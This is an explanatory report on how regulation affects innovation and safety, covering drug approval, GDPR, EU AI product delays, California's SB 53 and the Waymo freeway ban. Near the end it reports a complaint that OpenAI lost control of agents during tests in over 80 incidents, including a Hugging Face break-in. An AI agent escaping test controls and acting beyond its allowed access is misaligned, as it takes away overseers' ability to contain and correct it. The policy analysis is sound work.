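The race model assumes that rules make developers take precautions and that precautions slow them down. Both assumptions seem to hold in medicine, where new drugs became much rarer after the United States tightened its approval rules. The evidence on AI is thinner. Privacy law has delayed some AI products in Europe, but there is little sign so far that the newer AI laws have slowed development or made developers much more careful.

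Regulation's effect on speed is easier to measure than its effect on safety, because researchers can count the drugs, apps and patents that appear each year but not the accidents that a rule prevented.

### Drug approval

From 1938, US law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In the 1950s these reviews took about seven months on average, and by the end of the decade companies were introducing new drugs at a record rate.

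In 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work and gave the FDA more control over clinical trials. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the drug market before and after the change. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year based on new chemicals from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

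If the extra testing time caused the whole fall, companies were about 2.6 times as fast under the old rules. The race model's formula would then put the upper limit of the innovation zone at a setback risk of 62%. That limit counts only the companies' earnings, and few people would accept it for medicines, because patients bear most of the harm when a drug goes wrong.

The law probably caused only part of the fall, because drug research in Britain also became less productive in the 1960s, under different rules. Peltzman's main comparison is between missed benefits and wasted spending, so it leaves out the value of preventing a rare disaster.

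The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, applying the 1938 law, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The case is therefore better evidence for the older safety review, which had not stopped companies from introducing drugs at a record rate, than for the 1962 amendments that Congress passed in response.

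The harm from a delay also depends heavily on the product. Regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, within a year of the start of the pandemic, and another six months of review would have led to many more deaths. The same delay would do much less harm for a drug similar to several already on sale.

### Apps and start-ups under privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over the data that companies hold about them. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers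 by about a third in the long run.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. Without a control group, other changes in the Play Store at the time could be mistaken for effects of the law. A count of exits also treats an abandoned app the same as a popular one. The fall in new apps is more worrying, since nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

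The law achieved some of its aims. Apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), but the estimate of consumers' losses leaves out the value of that privacy.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* has a stronger design because it compares European start-ups with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the 2018 rollout, European start-ups closed fewer funding deals and raised less money, especially if they were new, worked with data or sold to consumers. DCI, which promoted the research, reported falls of 26.1% in the monthly number of deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised per deal, and cautioned that these were short-run effects. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later found that US investors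 had also become less likely to lead European funding rounds or to invest alone.

Some of that money may have gone to American start-ups instead. If so, the world lost less innovation than Europe did, and the comparison exaggerates the damage, because every dollar that moved lowered the European figure and raised the American one.

### Less innovation, or different innovation?

The best-known estimate of how much regulation reduces innovation concerns labour law. Before 2018, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, spend a minimum amount on training and share profits with its staff, among other duties (*Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, 2021). Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, fitted a model of growing firms to French data and estimated that these rules lowered innovation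 across the economy by about 5.4%, a loss to society equivalent to 2.2% of consumption.

The harm came only from lost incremental innovation. A firm near the threshold has little reason to make a small improvement if growing would bring many new duties, but a breakthrough may still be worth pursuing. Aghion and colleagues stress that they estimated the harm from the rules but not the benefits, which could be larger if society values job security highly enough.

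The threshold is the part most relevant to AI. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company just below that level might hesitate to grow. The leading laboratories are already far above it, so they cannot avoid the duties by staying small.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) argue that regulation mostly redirects innovation instead of reducing it. They counted applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU measures: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the proposal for the AI Act.

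| Measure and technology | EU | United States | Rest of world | EU, "high-quality" only | US, "high-quality" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy | 23% | 47% | 40% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal, green technology | 20% | 3% | 25% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act proposal, core AI | 98% | 79% | 102% | 127% | 105% |

*Growth in patent applications, from Tomić and Dragičević.*

Patents did not fall in any of the three fields, which counts against the strongest claims that EU rules stop innovation. But the rules could still have slowed growth. Tomić and Dragičević used data from other countries to estimate what Europe's share of privacy patents would have been without the GDPR. The actual share after the GDPR was 4.6 percentage points lower than this estimate. Three of the twelve countries or regions in the test had a result at least that low, so the gap could easily be chance.

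Europe's figures for high-quality patents look better, but this may be partly because of how "high-quality" is defined. A patent qualifies if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three. A patent filed jointly by a French and a German firm therefore qualifies, while one filed by a Californian and a Texan firm qualifies only if its inventors come from at least three countries.

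The AI row compares 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, the year the AI Act was proposed and three years before it became law, so it does not measure the Act's burden.

Green technology is the most plausible case of redirection, though Europe already led the field before 2019 and the Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan. Patents also grew faster in the rest of the world than in Europe. Carbon pricing provides clearer evidence. Tomić and Dragičević cite earlier studies which found that it shifted patents from combustion engines towards clean technologies. Like the charge on UNSAFE work described earlier, a carbon price leaves firms free to move quickly but lets them earn more by moving in a safer direction.

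Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and much more to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research budgets. This is weak evidence about safety rules because the index of regulation they used mainly measures barriers to competition, and their estimated shares of the gap add up to about 155%.

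### Have AI laws delayed AI products?

The best data on delays come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of the models later in the EU than in the United States, or withheld them from the EU. The figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 EU and UK cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, which limits training on personal data. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies.

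GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

The causes of late launches are also hard to establish from companies' public statements. Technology companies often blame EU rules, and Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, among those they cite. But a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame them for a delay it would have had anyway.

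Most of the delays did little to keep Europeans from the best models. The EU's longest wait for the top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on that model from the day of its US launch. In the first five months of 2026, no company delayed or withheld a public release in Europe. US export controls caused a bigger interruption when they led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

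Small technology companies report much worse effects in a survey by the industry group ACT. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK had launches delayed, and ACT reports that delayed models and launches cost each firm an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* says that a third of small European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The firms estimated their own losses, and ACT lobbies on their behalf. The AI Act also can't directly explain the British losses, since it is not UK law.

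Much of the Act has yet to take effect. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, were due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed to move them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for products such as toys and machinery (*Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*). GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* therefore casts doubt on the Act as a major cause of Europe's lag in AI and points to more immediate problems, including funding, energy costs and access to computing power. Firms may still hold back because they expect the rules, but nobody has measured that effect well.

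### Have AI laws changed what developers do?

SB 53 is the easiest US law to study because it has applied to the leading developers since January 2026, but it requires little of them. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California dropped an earlier bill's (SB 1047) requirements for safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and a shutdown capability. The legislature acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

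The law does make those frameworks binding, so it could still stop companies from ignoring or quietly weakening them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of 306 significant changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For example, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with one of "substantial" acceleration.

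The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. With those included, weakenings make up 48% of all significant changes, though a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one.

Zhu also checked whether companies told readers about the changes. The companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. With only three revisions before the law and five after, neither difference shows that SB 53 had an effect. AI models did all the independent checks of Zhu's coding, so a human might classify some changes differently.

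SB 53 led Anthropic to publish a separate compliance framework, which repeats the law's wording on revisions almost exactly and adds a promise to list changes to the framework. But Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the listed changes against the earlier text.

The first public dispute over a possible breach of California's new AI safety law came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated a high cybersecurity risk, apparently without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, called this a violation. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The head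 of the Midas Project described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

California's largest case against an AI developer relies on older law. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

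The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter a company worth more than a trillion dollars. But a court could count many more violations, such as one for each misled customer. The state has also asked for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change OpenAI's practices, either of which could matter much more.

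By then, OpenAI had tightened its test environments and added monitoring in response to the break-in, so the clearest change in safety practice followed an accident rather than a law. The laws' effects are also hard to separate from those of industry habits, because companies and governments have shaped each other's standards, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considered it too early to assess how the new laws affect safety practices or harm. California's first official summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027.

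### Driverless cars in California

Unlike frontier AI, driverless cars have a long safety record in ordinary use. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The department answered that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. The company had already halted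 them in California once that year, according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The ban could lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers. If Waymo were as safe on freeways as it is overall, its unusual failures would have to raise its injury rate more than fivefold before human drivers were safer. But the 82% lower injury rate behind this estimate comes from Waymo's own analysis and may be a poor guide to safety on freeways, where Waymo had offered passenger rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

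An average can also hide a fault that many cars share. Human drivers make different mistakes, but Waymo's cars run similar software, so a flaw that sends one car into a closed lane can do the same to many others. A car that hit a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people, and years with few minor injuries do not rule that out.

The department's response was fairly well targeted because it restricted the cars where they had failed and let them continue on city streets, where most of the safety benefit probably lies. In the race model's terms, the same product can be in different zones on different roads, and a regulator with enough data can treat those roads differently.

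### How far do these cases carry over to frontier AI?

Drug and driverless-car regulators had many small failures to learn from. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in public, and officials could act before anyone was hurt. A frontier laboratory's near misses happen inside the company, and if California's complaint is right, the public heard about only a third of OpenAI's. A regulator that waited for visible failures, as California did on the freeways, might not see any until a serious one occurred.

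Rapid change is a particular problem for approval rules. A drug remains the same molecule throughout a review and for decades afterwards, so years of testing can be worthwhile. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and a longer review would in effect ban it. Detailed legislation also becomes outdated. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports a study's argument that the EU's attempt to anticipate AI risks left its rules unable to adapt, while older US powers are more concrete and easier to enforce. California's suit against OpenAI is an example of the use of such powers.

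The European delays are weak evidence of how much a safety rule would slow frontier AI development. In most cases, the company postponed a launch in one market but kept training its next model, so the delays are almost no help in estimating the speed advantage in the race model. A late launch in Europe also would not protect Europeans from an accident during development in California. The 1962 drug amendments are a closer parallel because they applied before a product existed and companies could avoid them only by giving up the American market.

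Whether safety rules are worth their cost depends most on the size of the potential harm. Suppose frontier AI is worth $30 trillion, the market estimate Anthropic gave investors, and the rules cost a tenth of that, the top of Peltzman's range. At $10 million per life, as in the earlier estimate, the rules would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by 30 percentage points to justify their $3 trillion cost. For a disaster that killed 100 million, 0.3 percentage points would be enough.
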